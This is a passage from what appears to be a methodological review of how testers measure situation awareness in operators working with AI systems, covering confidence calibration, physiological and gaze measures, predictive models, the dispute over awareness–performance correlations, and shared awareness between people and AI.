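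That last rule could remove the most important item from a test of AI. If the AI misses every vehicle on the southern road, nearly all operators may wrongly reject the statement that there are vehicles on it. The tester would see a success rate of perhaps 10 percent, suspect the wording and delete the statement. It would be safer to show a doubtful statement to several people who have seen the full record. If they judge it correctly, the wording is sound and the operators were misinformed.

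In *Exploring Immersive Multimodal Virtual Reality Training, Affective States, and Ecological Validity*, Oliveira, Dias and colleagues (2024) used QASA to measure the awareness of 22 Portuguese firefighters who fought a house fire in virtual reality. On scales from −100 to 100, the firefighters averaged 46.4 for actual awareness and 47.2 for perceived awareness. The averages were nearly equal, but the correlation between the two scores was −0.12 (p = .59). The more confident firefighters knew no more than the rest, so the similar averages do not show that individual firefighters judged their own awareness accurately.

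Oliveira and colleagues add that 13 of the 22 rated their awareness higher than it was. This comparison requires the two scales to be equivalent, but zero means guessing on the actual-awareness scale and middling confidence on the perceived-awareness scale. Someone who guessed every answer and said so would score about 0 for actual awareness and −100 for perceived awareness, and would look severely underconfident.

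The lack of correlation is also less conclusive than it seems. The reported percentages are multiples of one-fourteenth, so each firefighter probably judged only fourteen statements, fewer than Edgar and colleagues' minimum. With fourteen statements and an average of 68 percent correct, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 14.6. On a rough calculation that treats all statements as equally hard, the reliability of the accuracy score was about .3, which limits its expected correlation with any measure of confidence to about .54. With 22 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from roughly −.52 to .32. The study therefore makes a very close relationship between confidence and knowledge unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

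### Knowing when to check the AI

Calibration matters in practice because operators use their confidence to decide what to verify. Moens and colleagues note that people need accurate judgements of their own awareness to monitor automation well and respond when it fails. Suppose that sending a drone to check something takes three minutes and that acting on a wrong belief costs ten. A check is worthwhile when

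(1 − confidence) × 10 > 3

or, in other words, when the operator is less than 70 percent sure. Operator A is 80 percent sure of her beliefs about the southern road. She expects a mistake to cost her two minutes on average, which is less than the cost of a check, so she sensibly decides not to look. But only 30 percent of those beliefs are correct, so the expected cost is really seven minutes. Her reasoning is sound, and she goes wrong because her confidence is.

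Operator B, who suspects that the AI is missing vehicles, judges the same twenty statements. He is 90 percent sure of eight and gets seven of them right. He guesses the other twelve, rating each at 50 percent, and gets six right. He gets 13 right in total, only one more than operator A, but his mean confidence is 0.66 and his proportion correct is 0.65, so his overconfidence is just 0.01. Under the 70 percent rule he checks the twelve guesses and finds six of his seven errors, while operator A checks nothing and so finds none of her eight.

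Based on queries alone, these two operators would seem almost equally aware, even though one would correct most of his mistakes while the other would act on all of hers. A low overconfidence score is not enough to identify the better operator. An operator who was right 65 percent of the time and rated her confidence at 65 percent for every statement would have a score of zero, but her ratings would not help her decide which answers to check. Testers should therefore also report how many of each operator's errors had confidence ratings low enough that the operator would check them. If they ask for confidence ratings throughout, they should include some missions without them, because being asked "How sure are you?" twenty times might make anyone more inclined to look again.

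## Inferring awareness from behaviour, body signals and performance

Queries interrupt the operator or add to her work, and surveys record only how aware she believes she is. Testers therefore often try to infer what she knows from her behaviour, body signals or performance, which they can record during the mission. These measures depend partly on her awareness but also on other things, so the inference can be wrong.

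| What the tester records | What the tester infers | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's ratings of her behaviour | Someone who works this way knows the situation | She follows good procedure with incomplete information |
| Her reaction to a planted event | She noticed the event and understood it | She noticed it but did not think it called for action |
| Where her eyes point | She took in what she looked at | She saw a truck without working out what it was doing |
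| Her brain activity or heart rate | She is mentally engaged with the situation | She is busy, worried or tired |
| The results of the mission | She knew enough to succeed | The AI did the work, or she was lucky |

### Observer scales

Observers can't see what an operator is thinking, but they can rate behaviour that should lead to good awareness, such as gathering information and focusing on the big picture. *Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises* (Strater, Endsley and colleagues, 2001) presents SABARS, a scale for rating such behaviour in infantry platoon leaders. The researchers tried it alongside SAGAT on experienced and inexperienced officers who led simulated missions in a town.

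Both measures distinguished the two groups, but SAGAT also showed what each group knew. The experienced officers were better at placing friendly and enemy forces on a map and understood more about the enemy's strengths, while the inexperienced officers understood more about their own side's. People designing training or displays can use this detail, which ratings of general behaviour can't provide.

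In a study of fourteen infantry participants, Moens and colleagues report that SABARS correlated positively with SAGAT. Fourteen people are too few to show how closely the two agree. If the correlation were .60, for instance, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from .10 to .86. A sample that mixes novices with veterans can also produce a correlation because observers recognise experienced officers, even if they cannot tell which of two equally experienced officers knows more about the situation.

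Most other observer scales come from health care, where awareness has proved one of the harder things to rate. Moens and colleagues describe a scale for surgeons on which observers agreed well about some skills but poorly about situation awareness, and a scale for anaesthetists on which situation awareness was the skill they agreed about least. This is unsurprising, because observers can hear how a surgeon communicates but have to infer what she understands. Researchers have also tended to validate these scales against other observer scales, which may share the same faults.

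A major advantage of using observers is that the mission doesn't have to stop. In *Assessing Situation Awareness in Field Training Exercises*, Matthews and Beal (2002) had infantry experts use SABARS to rate platoon and squad leaders in eight platoons of military cadets during a live exercise, where a freeze would have been impractical.

In the vehicle-flagging mission, Operator A works so methodically that she would probably score well on a general scale. A scale for operators of AI should therefore include behaviour such as checking unflagged video for vehicles the AI missed. Even then, the rating would not show whether she found them.

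### Reactions to planted events

A tester can also arrange an event that an aware operator should respond to. In the vehicle mission, he might send a truck down the southern road, using a type that the AI is known to miss, and see whether the operator reports it. If she does, she has almost certainly seen it, because the AI could not have told her, but the tester learns much less if she doesn't.

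In *Will You Be Aware?* (Qu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), participants performed chest compressions on a mannequin while an augmented-reality headset showed how deep and how fast the compressions were. After 30 to 40 seconds, the mannequin began to bleed or vomit. Once the participant reacted, or after five seconds without a reaction, the headset blocked the view, and the researchers asked what had happened, what it meant and what the participant planned to do. They rated awareness as good only if the answers made sense and the plan matched the participant's behaviour. Thirty people produced usable data, and the researchers rated awareness as good in 36 of their 60 trials.

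The answers often explained behaviour that an observer would have misread. One participant saw blood but did not understand what had happened and continued with compressions. When the siren of a virtual ambulance approached in another trial, only one of the original 36 participants tried to locate it. Most had taken the siren as a signal that the trial was over, but an observer would have concluded that almost nobody heard it. Their mistake was in comprehension (level 2), not perception (level 1). The researchers left the ambulance out of their analysis.

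Planted events also become less surprising after the first one. The share of trials with good awareness was about 31 percentage points higher for the second event than for the first, after allowing for differences between people and events. The first event is therefore the fairest test, but it gives only one yes-or-no result per person. If 18 of 30 operators notice it, the true rate could plausibly be from 42 to 75 percent.

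### Eye tracking

An eye tracker records the direction of gaze many times a second. Software separates fixations, in which the eyes rest on something, from saccades, the rapid jumps between them. In the chest-compression study, people who went on to show good awareness made larger and faster saccades in the 21 seconds before the event. They also spent about 19 percentage points less of their fixation time on the headset's graphics. This fits the worry that people can become so absorbed in a display that they miss what is happening around it.

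The same eye movements may mean different things in different tasks. Xiao and colleagues, whose participants watched moving objects on a screen, regard unstable or excessive saccades as a possible sign of inefficient search. Wide, fast eye movements probably help someone watching a whole room more than someone following a few dots. A tester therefore can't use a gaze pattern from one study as a score in another.

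The wider evidence is encouraging but uneven. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 articles and found that eye movements under conscious control, such as how long people look at something, correlated with direct measures of awareness. According to Moens and colleagues, blinking and pupil size did not. Ten of the reviewed studies used SAGAT or a variant, and in four of those ten at least one eye measure correlated significantly with the scores. Even this result may overstate the relationship, because a researcher who tries several eye measures is more likely to find a significant correlation by chance.

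Eye tracking is better at ruling out awareness than at establishing it. If operator A never looked at the southern video and nobody told her about the road, she cannot know what is on it. If she did look, she may still have missed the vehicles or misunderstood what they were doing. The tester can therefore check the gaze record against the list of what she needed to know, then query her about the things she did look at.

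Equipment also introduces errors. Qu and colleagues excluded six of their 36 participants because of problems such as failed eye tracking. They also left pupil size out of their predictive model because about 15 percent of the readings were 1 millimetre, which is implausibly small.

### Brain activity and heart rate

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers look for changes in particular rhythms, such as theta waves over the front of the head, which often accompany sustained attention and heavy use of working memory. Zhang and colleagues found consistently positive EEG results, but from too few studies to support a strong conclusion. Moens and colleagues put the number of studies at three.

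The experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows why such a correlation is hard to interpret. One measure of theta activity differed between people who rated their awareness higher and lower, and another differed between people who reported more and less workload. A tester who saw theta activity change during a mission could not tell from that alone whether the operator had lost track of the situation or had more to do. Xiao and colleagues therefore call their measures candidates that need further validation.

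Heart rate has the same problem. Three studies in the review by Zhang and colleagues compared it with SAGAT, and two found that people with a higher average heart rate had higher SAGAT scores. But heart rate also rises when work is hard, and a short task may end before it settles.

In the vehicle mission, the unsuspecting operator A is calm and the sceptical operator B is tense. Heart rate would correctly rank B as more aware, but only because his worry is justified. His heart rate would rise just as much if he were worried about an empty road. A tester cannot tell from heart rate, or from the EEG measures in these studies, which facts a person knows, and so cannot use them to work out what to fix.

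### Models that estimate awareness continuously

Several research groups have combined such signals in statistical models, hoping to track awareness from moment to moment without asking people questions. These models learn to reproduce the scores they are trained on, so a model trained on self-ratings will estimate perceived awareness, even if its inputs are objective.

#### Gaze during chest compressions

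Qu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from seven seconds of gaze data, whether a person would show good or poor awareness when the mannequin bled or vomited. It was right 83 percent of the time for people it had not been trained on, whereas always predicting "good" would have been right in 60 percent of trials. Its labels came from factual questions and observed behaviour, which are a sounder basis than self-ratings.

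The researchers cut each trial into many overlapping windows, but the result still depends on 60 labels. If all 60 were independent, an accuracy of 83 percent would have a confidence interval of about 72 to 91 percent. Two trials from one person are not fully independent, so the real interval is probably wider. Only 5 of the 24 "poor" labels came from a failure to understand the event or decide sensibly what to do. The network therefore mainly learned to predict whether people would notice something, which is level 1.

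The participants also filled in the SART survey. Their scores correlated at only .26 with the labels, which is about 7 percent shared variance. With a stricter label, which required correct answers at every level, the correlation was .15 and no longer significant. The researchers took this as a sign that the original label was more suitable. That reasoning is weak, because it uses a survey of doubtful validity to choose between two objective measures, and with 60 trials the difference between .26 and .15 could easily be chance.

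#### Bystanders giving first aid

Chang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Assessment of Bystander's Situation Awareness in Drone-Assisted First Aid*, estimated situation awareness from video alone. Students without medical training gave a mannequin naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, after a drone delivered it. The researchers divided eleven videos into 110 clips, and two experts rated the bystander's perception, comprehension and projection in each. A model then used people's positions, postures and distance from the drone to sort moments into three levels of awareness. It was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for always choosing the most common level.

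The experts inferred awareness from how the bystanders behaved, and nobody asked the bystanders what they knew. The model was trained to reproduce the experts' judgements, so even a perfect model would be no more accurate than the experts. It did worst on comprehension, where it chose correctly between two options 60 percent of the time. Always choosing the more common answer would have been right 53 percent of the time.

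The training data also contain fewer observations than their size suggests. Chang and colleagues turned 110 rated clips into nearly 93,000 labelled frames by drawing straight lines between the experts' ratings and resetting awareness to zero whenever the bystander began a new step. The reset is an assumption, and the bystander may well have remembered everything from the step before. The researchers then cut the frames into 0.3-second sequences and set aside a tenth of them for testing. If they drew these at random from all eleven videos, as the proportion suggests, most test sequences came within a fraction of a second of a training sequence. A fairer test would use people who do not appear in the training data.

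#### Operators in a nuclear control room

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, make the most ambitious claim, which is to calculate the probability that an operator has adequate awareness. From 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants, they identified eleven factors that affect awareness, such as training, stress and the quality of procedures. They then built a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates this probability at each stage as new evidence arrives. Many of the network's probabilities came from experts' judgements of the factors' importance, while skin conductance and pupil size were used to update its estimates of stress and attention.

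Chen and colleagues tested the model on 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, in one simulated accident lasting about 25 minutes. They report that it agreed with both SAGAT and SART. That would be remarkable, because SAGAT and SART usually disagree with each other. Their comparison has four points:

| Stage of the accident | Model | SAGAT | SART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.776 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
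| Fault recognition | 0.769 | 0.785 | 0.763 |
| Start of recovery | 0.764 | 0.781 | 0.758 |
| Stabilisation | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.756 |

The experiment could not have produced all of these values directly. The researchers paused the simulator for SAGAT queries only twice and gave participants SART once, at the end. They do not explain how they got four scores for each measure.

The numbers also barely change. The model's estimate falls by 0.014 from the first stage to the last, and a constant estimate of 0.77 would have come within 3 percent of every SAGAT and SART score in the table. A useful test would include moments when awareness was much worse, for example because an alarm had failed, and check whether the model's estimate fell along with the operators' scores.

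The statistical argument for agreement with SART fails too. Chen and colleagues compared the scores by analysis of variance, found no significant difference (p = .385) and concluded that they were equivalent. But the analysis used only 14 values in ten groups, so it could have missed a large difference. The ratio of between-group to within-group variation was 1.4 and needed to be about 6 to be significant. To show equivalence, the researchers needed to specify beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the confidence interval excluded differences of that size or larger.

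Even matching averages would not establish agreement. SAGAT and SART have different scales, so 0.78 on one does not mean the same as 0.78 on the other. Averages can also match when individual scores do not, as with the Portuguese firefighters. Chen and colleagues could have checked whether the operators with the highest SAGAT scores also had the highest SART scores and model estimates, which the four stage averages cannot show.

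A second part of the framework, a neural network, predicts SART ratings from the eleven factors, with an average error of 13.8 percent for overall awareness. Chen and colleagues suggest that it could replace the questionnaire. It might, but it would then estimate how operators would rate their own awareness. The network's published dimensions imply about 3,200 adjustable weights, which is a lot for an experiment with 41 people. The researchers acknowledge that it may have fitted quirks of their data.

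The Bayesian model may still be useful for organising what engineers know about the causes of poor awareness. To use it or any similar model as a measure, testers would need to compare its estimates with answers to randomly timed queries, using people and scenarios that were not used to build it. For operators who work with AI, those scenarios should include some in which the AI fails, because a model trained only on cases where the AI works may learn that people who attend to the AI's flags are well informed.

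### Whether performance can stand in for awareness

Performance is a convenient measure of awareness because testers usually record it anyway. Strater and colleagues object that inferring awareness from results is circular, because the tester assumes that good awareness produces good results, then takes good results as proof of good awareness. Xiao and colleagues add that people can perform badly for reasons unrelated to awareness, such as fatigue or an unfamiliar interface.

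*The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash et al., 2022) combined 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, which used ten measures of awareness. The mean correlation was .26, which means that awareness and performance shared about 7 percent of their variance (the square of the correlation). At that correlation, a tester who compared two random operators and assumed that the better performer was more aware would be right about 58 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance.

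The relationship between awareness and performance is probably stronger than the measured correlation, because both scores contain random error. If the awareness scores had a reliability of .5 and the performance scores .8, a true correlation of .41 would appear as .26. But testers have only the measured scores, and neither predicts the other well.

The correlations also vary widely around the average. Bakdash and colleagues estimate that individual correlations could plausibly range from −.15 to .60. In some tasks, then, performance is a fairly useful guide to awareness, and in others it is useless or slightly misleading. Sport may be one of the areas where the link is weaker. Moens and colleagues cite a review of sports studies in which SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because physical ability matters so much.

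Bakdash and colleagues also conclude that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. That is possible, but correlations alone can't show whether it is true. A better display might help greatly in the few situations where operators lack a crucial fact and make no difference elsewhere, which would produce a low average correlation.

### The dispute over Endsley's figures

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of SAGAT and SPAM is much more positive. It reports that awareness predicted performance in 89 percent of studies, with a mean correlation of .46, or 21 percent of variance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) argue in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that these figures come from how she selected results.

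Endsley gave a study the top score for prediction if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was positive and significant. When she averaged the correlations, she included only those that were significant or nearly so. Her stated reason was that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures", so a study might have measured some kinds of performance that its awareness scores would not be expected to predict.

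To see how much the selection mattered, Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the 46 papers and collected all 241 correlations reported in detail. About half were not significant, and 222 were below Endsley's mean. The mean of all 241 was .29, so by their calculation the selected results had overstated it by 56 percent.

The typical study had 24 participants. With that many people, a positive correlation has to be at least about .34 to be significant on a one-tailed test, or .27 to come close enough for Endsley to include it. Her average could not include any smaller correlation from a study of that size, even if the true relationship was zero.

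A similar problem arises when a study counts as a success if any one of its correlations is significant. If the true correlation is .29, a study with 24 people has a 41 percent chance of detecting it in a single comparison. With three independent comparisons, the typical number, the chance of at least one success rises to 79 percent. A modest relationship should therefore produce a high share of "predictive" studies. Bakdash and colleagues say that Endsley scored sensitivity in the same way, which is another reason for caution about SAGAT's 85.5 percent.

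Their own figure of .29 may also be too high, because the average could not include 139 further comparisons from 14 of the papers. The original researchers had evidently made these comparisons but either did not report them or described them only as non-significant.

Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, reply to an article that cited Bakdash and colleagues as evidence that the field relies on invalid concepts. They say that Bakdash and colleagues ignored how different aspects of awareness logically affect different aspects of performance, and they restate the figures of 89 percent and .46. They do not answer the charge that those figures exclude non-significant results.

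Their point about relevance is sound. Knowing how much fuel is left should not make a pilot shoot more accurately, and averaging in many such pairs would make awareness look less useful than it is. But statistical significance is a bad test of relevance, because it keeps irrelevant pairs that correlated by chance and drops relevant pairs from studies too small to detect the correlation. Researchers could instead ask experts to decide which pairs are relevant before anyone sees the results, then average all of those. That average might well be higher than .26, but until somebody does this, .46 is not a credible estimate of the typical relationship.

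A newer review, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combines 265 effects from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and finds a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. This is compatible with the conclusion of Bakdash and colleagues, who also call .29 a medium effect, and it does not resolve the disagreement. Of the seven influences on awareness in the review, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness. A tester should therefore be wary of comparing awareness scores from different tasks, even if the same instrument produced them.

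### How a good AI hides an unaware operator

AI can further weaken the link between awareness and performance, because the operator no longer has to know much for the mission to succeed. Suppose developers improve the AI so that it usually finds 28 of the 30 vehicles. Operator A confirms each flag and pays little attention to anything else. Operator B follows the traffic on both roads and searches the video the AI has not flagged. In one mission, trees cover much of the route and the AI finds only 10 vehicles.

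| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly | 3 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Vehicles reported when the AI finds 28 of 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Vehicles reported when the AI finds 10 of 30 | 10 | 22 |

In the ordinary mission, the two operators perform almost equally well, although B knows far more. Their results diverge only when the AI fails. If it fails in one mission out of twenty, A reports an average of 27.1 vehicles per mission and B reports 28.7. A tester who looked at the averages might credit both with good awareness, and the commander would not discover the difference until a mission in which trees hid twenty vehicles.

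Poor performance can also mislead, because a mission can go badly even when the operator's awareness is good. She may know exactly where the southern vehicles are but have no second drone to follow them, or a commander may ignore her report.

Performance is more informative when testers measure what the operator adds to the AI's work. In the mission with the trees, the AI missed 20 vehicles. Operator B found 12, or 60 percent, and operator A found none. This measure works best in missions where the AI misses a lot, so testers have to include such missions on purpose. It still covers mainly level 1, because operator B could find all 12 vehicles by searching every frame of video without realizing that they were heading for the bridge.

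## Measuring awareness of the AI and across the team

An operator who works with an AI has to keep track of both the AI and the situation. The National Academies suggest that research on awareness of the AI cover its status, assignments and goals, the validity of its data, its confidence, its ability to do the task and its next actions. Five queries cover most of that list. The table gives an example of each for 10:10 in the vehicle-flagging mission, when the AI has flagged all twelve trucks on the northern road and none of the eighteen vehicles under the trees on the southern road.

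| What the operator needs to know | Query | Correct answer | Source of the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI is doing | Which roads is the AI searching now? | Both | The AI's log of the video it processes |
| What it has and has not detected | How many vehicles in the area has the AI not flagged? | 18 | The AI's log, compared with an independent record of all vehicles |
| How certain it is | Which flagged truck has the lowest confidence score? | The last in the column | The AI's log of scores |
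| Whether it handles these conditions well | On which road is the AI more likely to miss a vehicle? | Southern | Earlier tests of the AI with and without tree cover |
| What it will do next | Will the AI flag the leading southern vehicle once it leaves the trees? | Yes | The AI's log a few minutes later |

If tasks can pass between the operator and the AI during a mission, the tester should also ask who is responsible for each one. An operator may think the AI is searching a road when it has handed that task back to her, so nobody is searching it.

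A query about the AI's certainty needs a second query about its reliability, because the two may not match. Suppose the AI gave fifty flags confidence scores of about 90 percent, but only thirty-five of them, or 70 percent, turned out to be vehicles. An operator who says that nine in ten such flags are right has read her screen correctly but overestimates the AI. The scores also cover only what the AI flagged, so they give no information about the vehicles it missed.

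### Why the truth about an AI is hard to establish

A log records what the AI did but not how well it usually performs in similar conditions. Finding that out requires testing the AI in such conditions. Suppose the AI found 8 of 20 test vehicles under trees and 19 of 20 on open road. Its true detection rate under trees could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 61 percent, so a tester can't fairly mark an operator wrong for saying "about half". The rate on open road is probably above 76 percent, so the tester can still score a question about where the AI performs worse.

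Mapping an AI's limits in this way takes a lot of testing. Four kinds of cover, three times of day and five types of vehicle make sixty combinations, which would require 1,200 trials at twenty vehicles each. Testers also have to think of the conditions first, and few would have thought to include the moon, which a Tesla interpreted as a traffic light. The National Academies mention this case and use the term "blind spots" for conditions that an AI cannot cope with.

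Old test results can also stop applying. An AI trained on images from one region may do worse in another, where the roads and vehicles look different. This is an example of concept drift, a change in the relationship between an AI's inputs and the correct outputs. In 2022 the National Academies found that the US Department of Defense had no system for periodically checking for drift.

Questions about why an AI did something are harder still, because the reason may not appear in any log. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a car on a private track that kept braking beside a traffic cone. The safety driver thought the cone was the cause. The researchers, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, had modified the car's planning network so that its choice of path depended on a few named concepts,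 such as "Approaching stopped vehicle". The network's value for that concept peaked just before the car braked, although no vehicle was there. The car still braked in the same place after the researchers removed the cone, so the driver's explanation was wrong.

The car still braked when the cone was removed, so it did not need the cone to brake. That test and the network's design both support the stopped-vehicle explanation. Testers can study other systems the same way, by changing one feature of the situation and running the AI again. In the vehicle mission, they could film the same truck with and without tree cover. When they mark answers, they also need to distinguish what the AI detected from what was actually there, because the car's network had detected a stopped vehicle on an empty road.

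A software update can change the right answers to questions about the AI. Suppose an old version of the AI flags 65 of 100 stored vehicle clips, and a new one flags 70 because it finds eleven vehicles that the old one missed but misses six that the old one found. An operator who learned what to expect from the old version is now wrong about seventeen clips, even though the AI has improved. Testers should therefore record the software version with every answer. The National Academies recommend testing with users before each update, particularly if it changes what the screen shows or how the system behaves.

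### Predicting the AI's next output

In a prediction task, people forecast what an AI will do in a given situation, and testers compare the forecast with what the AI does. For example, a tester might show the operator twenty clips of vehicles and ask whether the AI will flag each one. The tester can then run the AI on the same clips to get the answers, without needing to know how it works. If the AI gives different outputs for the same clip, the tester needs more than one run to score a prediction.

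The score depends largely on which clips the tester chooses. Suppose the AI flags 8 of the 20 vehicles. Operator A, who assumes that it finds everything, predicts 20 flags and is right 8 times, or 40 percent. Operator B, who suspects that it misses vehicles under trees, correctly predicts 7 of the 8 flags and 9 of the 12 misses, scoring 80 percent. But if the tester had used 30 easy clips and the AI had flagged the vehicle in 28 of them, operator A would have scored 93 percent with the same assumption. Testers should therefore include plenty of vehicles that the AI misses, and report accuracy separately for flagged and missed vehicles.

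A correct prediction can also rest on a false belief. In the car experiment, a driver who thought the cone made the car stop and an engineer who knew about the false detection would both have predicted a stop beside the cone. To distinguish their beliefs, an evaluator would have had to ask what the car would do without the cone. In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but only because a separate emergency system applied the brakes. The planning network had no input for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit him. Someone who thought the planner had detected the cyclist would still have correctly predicted the stop.

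Kenny and colleagues therefore asked about reasons as well as predictions. In an online study, nine experts and thirty other people watched recordings of the surprising events on the track. For each recording, they judged two possible reasons for what the car did, predicted what it would do if something were different, and rated their confidence. They then watched the same recording with the network's explanation and answered again. To combine accuracy and confidence, the researchers counted confidence in a wrong answer as negative. If confidence ran from 0 to 100, someone who went from 80 confidence in a wrong prediction to 60 in a right one would gain 140 points.

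People's predictions tended to improve when their understanding of the reasons did. But everyone saw the explanation on the second viewing, so the design can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of watching twice. A comparison group that watched twice without the explanation would have helped. Confidence ratings are as useful with predictions as with factual queries. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) compared three ways of explaining an image classifier, and with two of them, people were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

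Prediction tasks do not always measure situation awareness. Predictions about clips shown in a classroom test only the operator's mental model of the AI. To test her situation awareness, the tester has to ask during a freeze for a prediction about a vehicle that is on the road at that moment. To answer, she also needs to know where the vehicle is and what covers it.

### Using the three levels to test explanations

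Developers often add explanations to an AI so that people can understand its behaviour, and then ask users whether they understand it. The answers record perceived understanding. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, propose testing instead whether people have the information they need. They sort explanations by the three levels of situation awareness:

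- Level 1 explanations cover what the AI did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs.
- Level 2 explanations cover why it did so and what that means for its goals.
- Level 3 explanations cover what it will do next, what it would do in a different case, and what would have to change for it to do something else.

In the vehicle mission, a level 1 explanation might list the flagged trucks. A level 2 explanation might be that the AI missed a truck because branches hid its outline. A level 3 explanation might be that the AI will flag the truck once half of its outline is visible. A skilled operator could perhaps work out the level 3 explanation from the level 2 one, but Sanneman and Shah note that such inferences often need calculations that people can't do in the time available.

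Sanneman and Shah would use goal-directed task analysis to decide what each user needs to know about the AI, then test that knowledge with queries like those in SAGAT. Their example is a rover on another planet, with an engineer who looks after the vehicle and a scientist who looks after the research. The engineer might have to say how much charge the battery has (level 1), how much power the drive to the next site will take (level 2), and whether the rover can get there and finish its task (level 3). These queries are sensible, but none of them tests whether the engineer knows why the rover did something, which is what Sanneman and Shah mean by level 2. A tester who followed the example more closely than the definition could fail to notice that an engineer didn't know why the rover had changed its route.

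The proposed test covers only the AI's behaviour, which Sanneman and Shah describe as one part of a person's situation awareness. An operator might know exactly which trucks the AI has flagged, why, and which it will flag next, and still not know that thirty vehicles are heading for the bridge. Reading an explanation could even make this worse by taking her attention off the video. By contrast, *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) tested explanations built for each of the three levels, but its questions were about surrounding objects, the present situation and what would happen next. Asking both kinds of question and scoring them separately would show whether an explanation improves one kind of awareness at the expense of the other.

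Kenny and colleagues used Sanneman and Shah's approach in a second online study, with 99 participants. After each video the screen went blank, and people answered six two-choice questions, four on perception and one each on comprehension and projection. Half had seen the network's explanations, and the rest had seen the car's speed and steering. The explanations improved scores at all three levels in surprising events, most for perception. Part of the perception gain may only mean that people had read the display, because the perception questions were about the AI's inputs, which the explanations showed more directly than speed and steering did. The projection score for surprising events is based on only six two-choice answers per person, and someone guessing would get three right on average.

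The study also shows how hard it can be to obtain ground truth about an AI. The researchers filmed the videos on public roads, where a human drove the car for safety while the network ran in the background. They then picked moments when the driving resembled what the AI had done on the track. The correct answer to "Why is the car doing that?" was therefore their reconstruction of what the AI would have done and why. Replaying moments when the AI itself had been driving, as the first study did, would have given a more reliable record.

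### Team awareness and shared awareness

When several people or systems work together, testers have to decide whose knowledge to measure. The National Academies define team SA as the degree to which every member has the awareness their own role requires. They define shared SA as the degree to which members have the same awareness of the things they both need to know.

To measure team SA, the tester scores each member against that member's own list. Suppose the operator knows nine of the ten things she needs to know and her commander knows two of his five. Together they know 11 of 15, or 73 percent. That combined score is fairly high even though the commander, who decides whether to close the bridge, is badly informed. Reporting each member's score, or at least the lowest, makes this problem visible.

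Measuring shared SA requires comparing team members' answers. In *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) distinguish accuracy (how well an answer matches the truth) from similarity (how well two people's answers match each other). Suppose the AI in the vehicle mission also estimates how many vehicles are on each road and when they will arrive. The tester compares the AI's records with the operator's answers on ten items that both need.

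| Result | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Both right | 5 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 3 |
| Operator right, AI wrong | 1 |
| AI right, operator wrong | 1 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 0 |

They agree on eight of the ten items, so agreement is 80 percent. But they are both wrong on three of those eight, so they share correct knowledge of only five of the ten items, or 50 percent. For example, they might both wrongly believe that the southern road is empty, that twelve vehicles are in the area and that the first will arrive from the north.

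Saner and colleagues cite earlier work by Jones and Endsley that classes teammates' identical wrong answers as shared but inaccurate SA, but they do not count such answers as shared SA themselves. Their rule is safer for the main score, but testers should still report shared errors, because two teammates who make the same mistake are unlikely to correct each other. Saner and colleagues also count false facts against a person. Otherwise, someone who reports seven facts when there are seven to know could seem fully informed, even if two of the reported facts are false and two true ones are missing.

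Agreement is an especially poor measure when one teammate is an AI, because the operator may have copied its answers. In the example, the operator and the AI are each right on six items. If she copied everything, agreement would rise from 80 to 100 percent. Shared correct knowledge would also rise, from 50 to 60 percent, because she would pick up the item that only the AI had right. But the team would lose the item that only she had right, so the number of items that at least one of them had right would fall from seven to six. Testers should therefore also report how often the operator is right when the AI is wrong. In the example, she is right on one of four such items, and would be right on none if she copied the AI.

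People and AI systems do not need to share all of their awareness. The operator and the AI both need the vehicles' positions, but the AI may not need the commander's reasons for watching the bridge. How much awareness they need to share is still unclear, and the National Academies list it as a research question. They expect the answer to depend on the task and on whether responsibilities are fixed or can change during the mission.

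### The AI's own picture of the situation

The comparison above treats the AI's records as if they were a teammate's answers. Testers can often read the stored positions, counts and confidence scores at any moment without stopping the mission, but some questions may have no matching record. For example, software that flags vehicles may store each truck's position but nothing about its purpose, such as whether it is on a supply run or an attack. Testers should mark "no entry" separately from "wrong", because a missing entry leaves the operator to work out the answer herself, whereas a wrong one may mislead her.

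Different parts of a system may also hold different information. In the cyclist test, the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input for him, and the emergency system braked because a collision was imminent. A tester would have concluded that the AI was aware of the cyclist after reading only the perception log, but unaware of him after reading only the planner's concepts. For a test of human-AI teams, the most useful record is usually the one that determines what the AI does next.

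Some systems can answer a query in words, but the answer may not match the information that the system acts on. Kenny and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations built into the decision process from those produced afterwards by a separate method, which may not reflect how the system reached its decision. A tester can check a verbal answer against the stored data and against what the AI then does. If the AI reports that it is searching the southern road but its log shows no southern video, the log is the better evidence.

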